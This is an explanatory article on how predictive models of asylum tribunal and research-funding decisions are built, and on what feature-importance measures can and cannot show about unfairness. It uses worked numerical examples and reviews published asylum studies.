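# Using predictive models of administrative decisions to audit fairness: what feature importance can and cannot show

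## How tribunal and funding decisions become data for a predictive model

A decision model is a computer program that researchers train on the past decisions of an institution, such as an asylum tribunal or a research funder, to predict the outcome of a case from its recorded facts. These facts, called features, include the hearing date, the judge's name, the claimant's nationality and the legal ground of the claim. Once the model predicts well, researchers can rank the features by how much each contributes to its predictions. In studies of asylum, dates, judges and procedural details have often ranked above the legal grounds. Some readers take this as a sign that the tribunal treats people unfairly, or that law has little to do with its decisions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on where the data come from.

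### The path of an asylum claim

Asylum law in most countries starts from the 1951 Refugee Convention and its later protocol, to which 149 states are party. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, sets out the test in its guide *The 1951 Refugee Convention*. A refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution and cannot rely on that country's protection, or will not because of that fear. The persecution must be based on one of five grounds: race, religion, nationality, political opinion, or membership of a particular social group. A claim can fail on any part of this test, for instance if someone faces real danger at home but for none of the five reasons.

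The hard part is usually the evidence. People who flee rarely carry proof of what they fear, and the harm in question lies in the future. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, treat the task as a model case of judgment under uncertainty. The law handles the uncertainty with a standard of proof, which fixes how convinced the judge must be, and a burden of proof, which settles who loses when the judge cannot decide either way. In asylum cases the claimant generally loses. ("Judge" here means anyone who decides a claim, including tribunal members who hold another title.)

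The decision then depends largely on credibility, meaning whether the judge believes the claimant. According to Steps to Justice's *What happens at my refugee hearing?*, a Canadian guide for claimants, the judge weighs the claim form, testimony, documents, witnesses, and the person's earlier immigration file. An old study-permit application that contradicts the claim can seriously weaken it.

Canada supplies much of the data for this kind of research, and its procedure is fairly typical in outline. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's briefing for the *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026) describes the steps. An officer interviews the claimant, takes biometric data and decides whether the claim is eligible. Eligible claims go to the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal of first instance, where staff sort the files. The Division can consider a claim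 on paper alone if claims from that country or of that type have an acceptance rate of at least 80%, identity is clear and no complex issue arises. The other claims get a hearing. In 2025 the Board accepted 11,900 claims on paper, about 15% of the claims it finalised.

A refused claimant can usually appeal to the Refugee Appeal Division, which considers the merits afresh and can take new evidence. The claimant can then ask the Federal Court to review the result. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) explains that a March 2026 law bars people from the tribunal if they entered after June 2020 and claim more than a year after their first entry. An immigration officer assesses their risk instead, typically on paper.

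Any comparison between judges depends on how cases are assigned to them. Under the Canadian statute, as the Government of Canada had it online in 2022, a single member hears each matter unless the chairperson orders a panel of three. In the United States, immigration courts are supposed to assign asylum cases at random among the judges of a court. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a research group that analyses US government records, compares this to a drug trial, because random assignment should give each judge a similar mix of strong and weak cases. Judges can be compared on this basis only within one court, since caseloads and access to lawyers differ from court to court, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* points out. The courts must also keep assigning cases at random. A February 2026 entry in the Immigration Policy Tracking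 Project relays accounts from several lawyers that the government had moved all their Somali clients' cases to one judge in Louisiana, who had rejected 85.3% of asylum claims since 2020.

Applicants for a research grant respond to a funding call with a proposal, a budget and a record of past work. Staff check that each application is eligible and typically send it to outside reviewers, who score it on published criteria such as originality and feasibility. A panel then discusses the scores and ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Because the budget is fixed, a good proposal can fail because others were better, whereas granting one refugee asylum does not, in law, use up another's place. The resulting data still look much like asylum data, with a yes or no for each case and a set of recorded facts about it.

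### What a case record holds and leaves out

*AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of Canadian decisions, with 59,112 documents from 1996 to 2022. The cover page of a typical decision lists the tribunal, the date and place of the hearing, the date of the decision, the judge and the lawyers. The body covers the claimant's story, the evidence and the reasons for the decision. To turn that text into features, the team trained a language model to tag phrases that mention, for example, credibility, a legal ground or a piece of documentary evidence.

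The tagger identified some features much more accurately than others. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed phrases and false alarms, it scored 98 for places, 89 for dates, 79 for credibility and 50 for legal grounds. The decision model therefore receives more reliable data on dates than on legal grounds, and may rely on dates partly for that reason. The outcome is often inferred too. The team determined it by keyword search and manual review in 1,682 cases, then used a classifier to label another 30,944, of which 5,971 were labelled "uncertain".

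The largest omission is the strength of the evidence. A record may show that the claimant submitted a police report, but not, in a form that a model can use as a feature, how convincing the report was or whether the testimony stayed consistent under questioning. US records have the same gap. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared asylum outcomes across immigration courts in 2016, it could not control for the facts and merits of individual applications because the courts' case management system did not allow it. A strong claim and a hopeless one can therefore have the same recorded nationality, legal ground, city and year.

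Published decisions are also a poor sample of all decisions. Rehaag notes that the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada has published only a small fraction of its first-instance reasons, and that these lean heavily towards refusals, partly because for much of the period judges did not typically write reasons when they granted protection. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), who trained decision models on AsyLex, report a refusal rate of 72.9% for the dataset in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*. The Board reports that it accepted 63% of claims at first instance in the last nine months of 2025. The periods differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

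AsyLex also mixes different kinds of proceeding. The team could identify the tribunal in 23,022 documents, and 92% of those decisions came from the Refugee Appeal Division. The share must be lower across the whole collection, because the division opened only in December 2012 and about 45% of the documents date from 2012 or earlier. One of the two sample records in the 2023 paper comes from a different body, the Immigration Appeal Division, which mostly hears disputes over family sponsorship. Winning an appeal means overturning an earlier refusal, which differs from winning at first instance, but a model trained on the whole pool treats the two as the same outcome.

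We can sort features into four kinds. Procedural features describe how the case ran, such as which judge heard it or whether the hearing took place in person or by video. Temporal features place the case in time, such as the hearing date and the year of the decision. Demographic features describe the claimant, for example by nationality or gender. Legal features concern the legal test, such as the Convention ground and the finding on credibility. Any feature that helps to predict the outcome is a cue, and cues come in the same four kinds.

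These names describe what a feature records, but not whether the law allows it to count. Nationality is demographic, but it matters legally because the danger a person faces depends heavily on the country they would return to. Canadian judges have long weighed a delay in claiming when they assess credibility, so the gap between two dates can also matter legally. The absence of a hearing looks purely procedural, but Canadian law lets the tribunal accept a claim without a hearing and forbids it to reject one that way, so the feature is associated with acceptance. Judges record a credibility finding together with the result, so it is as much a part of the decision as an input to it.

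Researchers also group features differently. Barale and colleagues put the judge, the dates and the city into one "contextual" group, and their group for references and procedure includes legal citations and supporting evidence. They therefore count as procedure some things that most people would consider law.

### Trees, forests and neural networks

The simplest decision model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, judges refused 730 and granted 270. The training program tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates refusals from grants. In this example, that question is whether the record mentions a credibility problem. Judges refused 560 of the 600 cases with such a problem. Of the 400 without one, they refused 170 and granted 230. The program then looks for the next best question within each group. For the 400 cases,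 it might be whether the hearing took place before 2010, which gives 150 older cases with 100 refusals and 250 newer ones with 180 grants. The program stops when further questions improve the separation too little, and the tree predicts the majority outcome in each final group. This small tree gets 560 + 100 + 180 = 840 cases right. It uses the hearing date, even though the example contains no information about whether any judge considered it.

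A single decision tree tends to fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it. A random forest reduces this problem by building hundreds of trees, each from its own random sample of the cases, and by considering only a few randomly chosen features for each question in a tree. The trees make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in a majority vote.

A neural network takes a case as a row of numbers, which can encode features or the words of a document. Each unit in the network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a small network, such as the one Barale and colleagues trained on the text of decisions, a first layer of units feeds a second, and the second feeds an output that can be read as the probability of a grant. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program compares the output with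 the real outcome, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over thousands of cases. The finished network may predict very well, but it is hard to tell from its many weights what the predictions depend on.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Any of these models could memorise the cases it was trained on and score well on them. Researchers therefore split the cases into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they hold back until the end. In one experiment on AsyLex, Barale and colleagues trained on 20,186 records and tested on 5,046. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the prediction matches the recorded outcome.

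That figure means little without the base rate, the share of cases with the more common outcome. In the earlier example, 730 of the 1,000 cases were refusals, which is close to the real proportion in AsyLex. A program that always predicts refusal would be 73% accurate on those cases but would miss every successful claim. If the small tree were as accurate on new cases as on the cases used to build it, its 84% would be eleven points better than always predicting refusal. The gain can be much smaller in practice. In the AsyLex experiment, which used only details from the cover page, always predicting refusal was 72.36% accurate, and the most accurate model reached 74.79%.

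The base rate also changes from one dataset to the next. *SIDU-TXT* (2024), a paper on explaining the output of text classifiers, uses 14,987 case files from the Danish Refugee Appeals Board, which rejected 83% of the claims. A model with 80% accuracy would be of some use on the Canadian documents, but on the Danish ones it would be less accurate than always predicting rejection.

A decision model learns what judges decided, not what they should have decided, however accurate it is. If a tribunal wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for ten years, the most accurate model will refuse such claims too, and those predictions will count as correct when tested on data from the same ten years. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, makes this objection to the idea that good predictions would justify replacing judges, because a model has to reproduce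 bias to predict biased decisions well. There is also no record of the correct decisions to check the model against. Appeal rulings help a little, but they are also human decisions and exist only for contested cases. Similarly, a model trained on funded and unfunded grant proposals learns the preferences of panels, whether or not the panels picked the best science.

### From a ranking to a charge of unfairness

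Feature importance measures how much a model relies on each feature, and there are several ways to compute it. If the hearing date ranks as the most important feature in a model of asylum decisions, the ranking shows that this model, on these data, relies heavily on the hearing date.

Saying that the date influences the decisions is a further claim. It means that the same person with the same evidence would have got a different answer at another time. The date might instead be correlated with something else, such as a war that brought people with stronger claims in certain years. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the ranking, for instance from courts that assign or schedule cases at random.

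Even if the date does influence decisions, the influence may be proper. A new statute or a change of regime in the country of origin can rightly alter outcomes from one month to the next. To show unfairness, people therefore need a standard for which reasons are legitimate and evidence that none of them explains the difference. People also conclude that law did not decide the cases. To support that, they need evidence of what reasons the judges gave and whether the outcomes would have changed if the legally relevant facts had been different.

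## What feature importance measures

To say that a decision model relies on the hearing date can mean several things. Grant rates may differ between dates, or the date may add information that the other features lack. The model's formula may use the date, or a different date might have led to a different decision. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these meanings by asking what it would take for a feature to have no importance at all. Write Y for the outcome (1 for a grant, 0 for a refusal), Xⱼ for the feature in question, X₋ⱼ for all the other features, and f for the model's prediction. Each meaning then has its own zero:

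- Association: Y is independent of Xⱼ, so the grant rate is the same at every value of the feature.
- Added information: Y is independent of Xⱼ among cases that share all their other features.
- Use by the model: f never changes when Xⱼ changes and X₋ⱼ stays the same.
- Causal effect: setting Xⱼ to another value by intervention would leave the chance of a grant as it was.

Examining the model can settle only whether f uses the feature. The other three conditions are about the cases and the people who decided them.

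The four answers can easily differ. Suppose that two judges hear equal numbers of claims from two countries. One judge grants every claim from the first country and refuses every claim from the second, and the other judge does the reverse. Each judge grants half of the claims they hear, and claimants from each country succeed half the time, so neither the judge nor the country is associated with the outcome on its own, yet together they determine it completely. Or suppose that lawyers help claimants only by finding better documents. If the record includes the quality of the documents, the presence of a lawyer adds no information about the outcome, even though hiring one changed it. Sometimes two of the answers must agree. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if cases are assigned to judges at random, the judge is associated with the outcome exactly when the judge has a causal effect on it.

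### Four measures and their formulas

Impurity importance exists only for trees and forests. It starts from the Gini index, which measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of cases are. If a share p of the group are grants, the index is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all outcomes are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Each question in a tree divides a group into two parts that are, on average, less mixed than the whole. The feature used in the question gets credit for the drop:

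impurity importance of Xⱼ = Σ (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × (Gini index of the group − average Gini index of its two parts)

The sum covers every question in the tree that uses Xⱼ, and the average weights the two parts by their size. A forest averages the result over its trees.

In the small tree from the previous section, 27% of the 1,000 invented cases are grants, so the Gini index starts at 0.394. The question about credibility splits the cases into a group of 600 with an index of 0.124 and a group of 400 with an index of 0.489. Their weighted average is 0.270, so credibility gets 0.394 − 0.270 = 0.124. The question about the hearing date then lowers the index of the 400 cases from 0.489 to 0.419. Those cases are 40% of the total, so the date gets 0.4 × 0.070 = 0.028.

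A program can add up these drops while it builds the trees, with almost no extra computation. Loecher (2020) points out in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* that impurity importance is the default in most random forest software. It is also the hardest of the measures to interpret. Raskutti and colleagues could not match it to any one meaning of importance, because it mixes association and added information with side effects of how the program chooses its splits.

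Permutation importance works for any model. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 together with random forests. The analyst trains the model once and measures its error on test cases. The analyst then shuffles one column of the data, so that each case keeps all its other entries but takes its value for this feature from a randomly chosen case. The same model predicts again, without retraining, and the importance is the rise in error:

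permutation importance of Xⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ))]

Here X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, E is an average over cases, and L is the loss, such as the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability of a grant. Because f stays fixed, the result measures how much this particular model uses the feature to predict correctly.

For leave-one-out importance, the analyst removes the column and trains a second model, f₋ⱼ, on what remains:

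leave-one-out importance of Xⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Retraining the model without a feature comes closest to measuring the information that feature adds, because the new model can use the other features to make up for the loss. The result still depends on the type of model. If grant rates vary by season, a model that can only fit a straight line to the hearing date will get worse when it loses a separate month column, even though the date already contains the month. A more flexible model would lose no accuracy. The method also takes more computing, since the model must be retrained for each feature.

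Shapley importance adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Let v(S) be the amount by which a set S of features lowers the error, compared with a prediction that uses no features. The analyst adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one lowers the error when it comes in, and averages this over all possible orders:

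Shapley importance of Xⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers all sets S that leave out feature j. The number of features is p, the number in S is |S|, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The scores add up to the model's total gain over a prediction without features. In the example with two judges and two countries, each feature is worth 0 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, so each gets 0.125. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so programs sample only some of the orders. Many software packages use a similar name for a different measure, the average absolute size of the Shapley values for individual predictions, known as SHAP values. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) explains that this average describes how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not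 it makes them more accurate.

Gradient attributions for neural networks use the slope of the prediction with respect to each input. A saliency map shows the size of that slope, |∂f/∂xⱼ|, for a single case. The slope can be close to zero when the network is very confident, even if the input was decisive. Raskutti and colleagues saw this in a network that recognises handwritten digits, where the saliency maps for its most confident correct answers were almost blank. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral reference input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the slopes on the way: (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα. This avoids the blank maps, but the result depends on the choice of reference input, and positive and negative slopes can cancel out. Both methods describe how the network responds to its inputs, but they do not use the actual outcome of the case,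 so they cannot show whether an input makes the prediction more accurate.

### Two judges and a hearing room

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Two judges hear the same number of claims, and Judge A grants 80% of claims while Judge B grants 20%. Each judge always sits in their own hearing room, so the hearing room column exactly duplicates the judge column.

Without any features, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a grant for everyone, and the squared error is 0.25. A model given the judge's identity predicts 80% or 20%, and its squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The judge's identity therefore reduces the squared error by 0.09, and the room alone reduces it by the same amount.

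| Measure | Judge | Hearing room |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley importance | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Permutation importance, model uses only the judge | 0.18 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, model averages judge and room | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Leave-one-out importance is zero for both the judge's identity and the room because each can be inferred from the other when the model is retrained. Shapley importance averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added gets 0.09 and the second gets zero, so each has an average of 0.045.

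Permutation importance depends on how the model combines the two columns. If the model uses only the judge, shuffling that column gives half the cases the wrong judge. The error in those cases is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52, while in the other half it stays at 0.16. The average is 0.34, a rise of 0.18. This is twice the amount by which knowing the judge reduces the error, because the model now makes confident predictions from false information and does worse than it would with no information. If the model instead averages what the judge and the room suggest, a wrong judge moves the prediction only to 50%. The error in those cases is 0.25, so the overall average is 0.205, a rise of 0.045.

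In a random forest, each tree picks at random between the judge and room columns because both lower the Gini index by the same amount. Knowing the judge lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.32, and the forest would divide this drop of 0.18 roughly equally between the two columns.

The predictions are the same throughout, at 80% for one judge's cases and 20% for the other's. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out scores might conclude that it makes no difference who hears the case, even though the judges' grant rates differ by 60 percentage points. None of the numbers shows whether the judge or the room affects the outcome. The tribunal could find out by having the judges swap rooms.

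### Features with many values

A yes-or-no feature, such as whether the claimant had a lawyer, gives a tree only one way to divide a group. A column with the names of 20 judges gives it 524,287 ways, and a hearing date allows a cut between any two days on which the tribunal sat. With so many options, one will often separate grants from refusals fairly well by luck, and that split counts toward the feature's impurity importance like any other.

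*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) tested impurity importance on 120 simulated cases with a coin-flip outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A good measure would have scored the five features alike, but over 1,000 repetitions impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Loecher later repeated the experiment, but made the two-category feature move the probability of the outcome from 35% to 65%. That feature had the lowest average impurity importance of the five, even though the other four were still noise.

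The bias grows with the depth of the trees. No split can raise the average Gini index of the cases used to build the tree, so a feature's score never falls as the tree gets deeper. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider an extreme case where every feature is noise and the tree keeps splitting until each final group has only one outcome. The noise features' scores then add up to the full Gini index before the first split. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that if the noise features are independent of one another and of the relevant features, their expected total score is at most a constant times d × log(np) ÷ m. Here d is the depth of the tree, n the number of cases, p the number of features and m the smallest allowed size of a final group.

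Li and colleagues' simulations agree with the formula. In the first, with 200 cases and five features, the scores of the irrelevant features dropped sharply as the minimum size of a final group rose from 1 to 50. The second had 1,000 cases and 50 features, each with between 2 and 51 possible values. Only five features mattered, all among the ten with the fewest values. Each importance measure was scored by how often it ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. With deep trees, impurity importance scored 0.12, so irrelevant features usually outranked relevant ones. With at least 100 cases in each final group, it scored 0.63.

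Li and colleagues' remedy uses the cases left out when each tree was built. Recalculating the Gini drops on those cases barely helped, with a score of 0.18, because the recalculated drops are still almost never negative. Li and colleagues instead check whether the changes in prediction at a feature's splits go in the same direction as the real outcomes of the left-out cases, so the contributions of splits that arose by chance tend to cancel out. This version scored 0.76 with deep trees.

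Other remedies change how the trees are built or correct for the importance a feature gains by chance. Strobl and colleagues recommend using a statistical test to choose the feature before finding the best split, and growing each tree on a random subset of cases drawn without replacement. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct impurity importance so that it does not favour features with many categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original. A more recent method for random forests, *ShadowVIMP*, selects features by permutation while controlling for the number of features tested.

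Shapley values can also overstate a feature's importance. Loecher trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and included the passenger's meaningless ID number. Both impurity importance and SHAP values gave the ID number a sizeable score, because both were calculated on cases used to train the forest. Permutation importance, calculated on cases held out of training, did not give it a sizeable score. A file number in an asylum dataset could mislead in the same way.

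Permutation importance has a weaker form of the same problem. In the coin-flip experiment, its average was close to zero for all five features, as it should be, but the scores of the feature with 20 categories varied most from run to run. In any single dataset, such a feature can rank near the top or the bottom by chance. Permutation importance also needs a model that predicts reasonably well. In the 50-feature simulation by Li and colleagues, it scored only 0.49, and they suggest that the model was too inaccurate for shuffling a relevant feature to have a visible effect.

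### Correlated features and impossible cases

Most features in a case file partly overlap with others, as nationality does with language, judge with city, and hearing date with the law in force. Overlap lowers leave-one-out importance, because the other features can stand in for the missing one, but it often raises permutation importance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, trace this increase to two causes: trees tend to split on correlated features more often, and shuffling a single column further inflates their importance.

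Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three pairs of nearly identical features, and they added twelve noise features. Permutation importance was high for both members of each pair, but leave-one-out importance was no higher for these six features than for the noise features.

Shapley importance divides credit among features, and can give some to a feature that has no role of its own. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulate an outcome that depends on only one of two features, which have a correlation of 0.6. Alone, the second feature can account for 0.6² = 36% of what the first explains. It adds nothing once the first is known, so the Shapley formula gives it half of 36%, or 18% of the total. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose that a feature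 should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information to the others. Their rule assumes that no feature is an exact function of the rest, so an analyst would have to drop either the judge or the room before applying it.

Whether such effects count as errors depends on the purpose of the analysis. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, a simulation study in medical statistics, makes this point about genetics, where a high score for a marker close to the responsible gene helps researchers find the gene. Similarly, an auditor checking whether other columns reveal the judge's identity may want those columns to score highly. The auditor would need a different measure to find out how much knowing the judge improves predictions based on the legal facts.

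A more serious problem with permutation importance is that shuffling one column on its own creates cases that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling makes the model predict for pregnant men. In asylum data, shuffling the judges would assign a 2020 hearing to a judge who retired in 2005. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary, yet they count as much as any others in the importance score.

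Hooker and Mentch used simulations to measure how much correlation between features distorts permutation importance. In the first, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases gave the correlated pair higher permutation importance than the other three, and often higher than a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression, which extends its straight lines correctly into regions without data, ranked the features correctly. In a second simulation, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. The forest's predictions depended on the other feature only in regions without data, and shuffling moved many cases into those regions.

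One way to avoid impossible cases is to retrain the model without the feature, as leave-one-out importance does, so that it predicts only for real cases. Another is to replace the feature's value with one that is plausible given the rest of the file. For a hearing in Toronto in 2020, this conditional permutation would draw only from judges who could have heard it. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, train a second forest to generate realistic cases and take several replacement values from it for each real case. Their method can handle both numbers and categories, which matters for tribunal data. The analyst has to decide how closely the replacements must fit the rest of the file. Replacements that fit very closely hardly differ from the original values, so the test can miss features that matter,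 while a loose fit brings back impossible cases and can make useless features appear significant.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reject unrestricted shuffling altogether. They propose three replacements, two of which use a Gaussian transformation to generate replacement values, and report that these reduce or eliminate predictions for impossible cases. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, takes a more moderate view. Drawing replacement values without regard to the other features shows what the prediction function would do if someone intervened on that input. That could be useful for testing a program that an agency uses to decide claims, but it is less useful when the model is only a stand-in for human judges, who never faced the impossible cases.

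Conditional permutation also changes what the analyst measures. Once the room is known, only one judge is plausible, so there are no values to exchange and both features score zero. Like leave-one-out importance, the score now measures the information a feature adds to the others. When features overlap heavily, it can help to remove them together. Dropping both judge and room raises the error by 0.09, which is the correct value of the information they share. However, the analyst must choose the groups in advance and cannot tell from a group's score which feature is responsible.

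### Equally accurate models

In the two-judge example, a model can put weight w on the judge and 1 − w on the room, and its predictions for real cases are the same for any w. The permutation importance is 0.18w² for the judge and 0.18(1 − w)² for the room. With w = 0.9 the scores are 0.146 and 0.002, and with w = 0.1 they are reversed. In a neural network, the arbitrary starting weights can determine which mixture of the two columns the trained model uses.

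With real data the features are not exact copies and the models not exactly equal, but the problem is similar. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model of a given type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

R(ε) = {f : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

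The analyst then reports the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any of these models. If the hearing date is important in all of them, no model of that type can predict about as well without it. If the range starts at zero, at least one of the models does not rely on the date. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends the idea from single features to combinations by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its features' importance scores. In the two-judge example, the points form a curve along which one feature's importance rises as the other's falls.

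The set of good models depends on the sample of cases. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each sample, and combines their scores into a distribution for each feature. The main obstacle is that finding all good models is computationally hard for all but simple model types, and large forests and neural networks are far from simple. The result also depends on ε, the amount of accuracy a model may give up and still count as good, which has no natural value.

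Burk and colleagues distinguish three things that an importance score can describe: one fitted model, a training method applied to fresh samples, and the best possible prediction from the features. When a program decides cases itself, the fitted model is the right thing to study. When a tribunal decides them, it doesn't use the researcher's model, so even a score that describes that model perfectly may reveal little about the tribunal. An audit of past human decisions therefore needs scores that describe the best possible prediction, or at least results that hold across many good models.

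### Small samples and confidence intervals

Even with a well-chosen measure, a ranking from a few hundred cases can be wrong by chance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the true importance exactly. They trained models on 200 or 1,000 cases with 10 or 50 features, some of them correlated in pairs. For three popular programs that build trees in sequence, the leave-one-out rankings had an average correlation with the true ranking of 0.74 to 0.78 when the relationships were curved, and 0.65 to 0.71 when features mattered only in combination. Newer models, pretrained on large numbers of tables, reached about 0.81 and 0.74 respectively. These rankings are fairly accurate, but some neighbouring features will be in the wrong order. The simulated data also contained four times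 as much signal as noise, which made them an easier test than the asylum records in AsyLex, where predictions from cover-page details were barely better than the base rate.

The simplest precaution is to average the results over many shuffles and many divisions into training and test data, because both involve chance. The differences between repetitions can yield a confidence interval, but the usual formula makes it too narrow because the training sets share most of their cases. Burk and colleagues provide a corrected version. They cite advice to use 10 to 15 repetitions for permutation importance, and a more recent recommendation of 25, each with 90% of the data for training. They also warn about testing many features at once, because with 20 useless features and a 5% threshold, one will look significant on average. Standard corrections limit either the chance of any false alarm or the share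 of false alarms among the features that pass.

Reliable confidence intervals for Shapley importance have taken longer to develop. Burk and colleagues do not present the existing intervals as confidence intervals, because nobody had established how often they contain the true value. Gnasso developed intervals for conditional Shapley importance and tested them on 500 simulated cases with five independent features. Over 100 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. However, the mathematics assumes continuous features, and a judge's name or a legal ground is categorical. The intervals also give a range only for what a feature contributes to the model's predictions, and those predictions may be poor.

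A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from a limited sample. With a million cases from the two judges, the intervals for leave-one-out importance would be very narrow and close to zero, even though the judges' grant rates would still be 80% and 20%.

### No sign and no effect size

Importance scores do not show whether a feature is associated with more or fewer grants. The scores would be the same whether Judge A granted 20% of claims and Judge B 80%, or the reverse. A high score for nationality could mean that claimants from a given country do unusually well or unusually badly.

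The scores are also not effect sizes. If two judges have equal caseloads, knowing which judge heard a case lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between their grant rates. A gap of 60 points gives 0.6² ÷ 4 = 0.09, and a gap of 20 points gives 0.01, so a gap one third as large gets one ninth of the importance. The score would also fall if one of the judges heard only a few cases, even if the gap stayed the same.

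Analysts often use partial dependence to measure the direction and size of a feature's effect on predictions. They set the feature to the same value in every case, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. The model that uses only the judge gives an average predicted grant rate of 80% for Judge A and 20% for Judge B. The model that averages judge and room gives 65% and 35%, because this method too creates impossible cases, with half of the altered cases putting a judge in the wrong room. For dates and other continuous features, accumulated local effects reduce this problem by making only small changes around values that occur together in the data. For the two judges, comparing their actual grant rates shows the direction and the full 60-point gap without any model.

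## Three studies that ranked the predictors of asylum decisions

Three teams have trained random forests on asylum decisions, one team each for the United States, Denmark and Canada, and published a ranking of the features by importance. The top feature was the judge's average grant rate in the United States, the claimant's religion in Denmark and the hearing date in Canada. Some of this variation must come from differences between the tribunals. Judging by the published figures, much of it probably comes from which features each team had and how random forests score them.

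### A judge's other decisions in the United States

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used records of 492,903 hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. They combined TRAC's court records with weather readings and counts of refugee-related words in the news to get 137 features in six categories. Case information included nationality, family size, the hearing date and whether the claimant had a lawyer. Judge information included the judge's gender, law school and years of experience. The trend features summarised other decisions by the same judge or court, such as the number of grants among the judge's previous five decisions. Chen and Eagel name no feature that records the Convention ground or a finding on credibility.

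For each year, they trained a forest of 1,000 trees on all cases from earlier years and then predicted that year's decisions. Accuracy dipped in the mid-2000s and reached 82% by 2013. The middle column below shows how feature importance was divided among the predictors in the forest at the end of 2012.

| Category | All features | Without features that use later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 49% | 27% |
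| Case information | 20% | 28% |
| Judge information | 11% | 20% |
| Court information | 7% | 9% |
| News | 7% | 9% |
| Weather | 2% | 3% |

The judge's average grant rate alone had an importance of 17.9%, compared with 2.4% for nationality and 0.7% for the judge's ID number. Chen and Eagel concluded that trend features and judge characteristics, "features that may seem unfair", were the main drivers of grants. They did not determine why a judge's decisions resemble one another over time, but suggested learning, habit or taste as possible explanations.

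The right-hand column exists because some trend features used information from the future. For each case, the judge's average grant rate left out that case but included the judge's later decisions. The abstract nevertheless presents the 82% as based only on data available up to the decision date. Chen and Eagel disclose the problem near the end of the paper and report a second forest without these features. In that forest, nationality rose from 2.4% to 10%, and case information narrowly became the largest category.

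An average grant rate that leaves out only the current case can even reveal that case's outcome. Suppose a judge granted 300 of 1,000 claims over a career. The average is then 299 ÷ 999 for every case the judge granted and 300 ÷ 999 for every case the judge refused, so a tree that splits between those two values would sort the judge's cases perfectly. The forest's overall accuracy of about 80% suggests that it made little use of this difference, if the feature was built this way.

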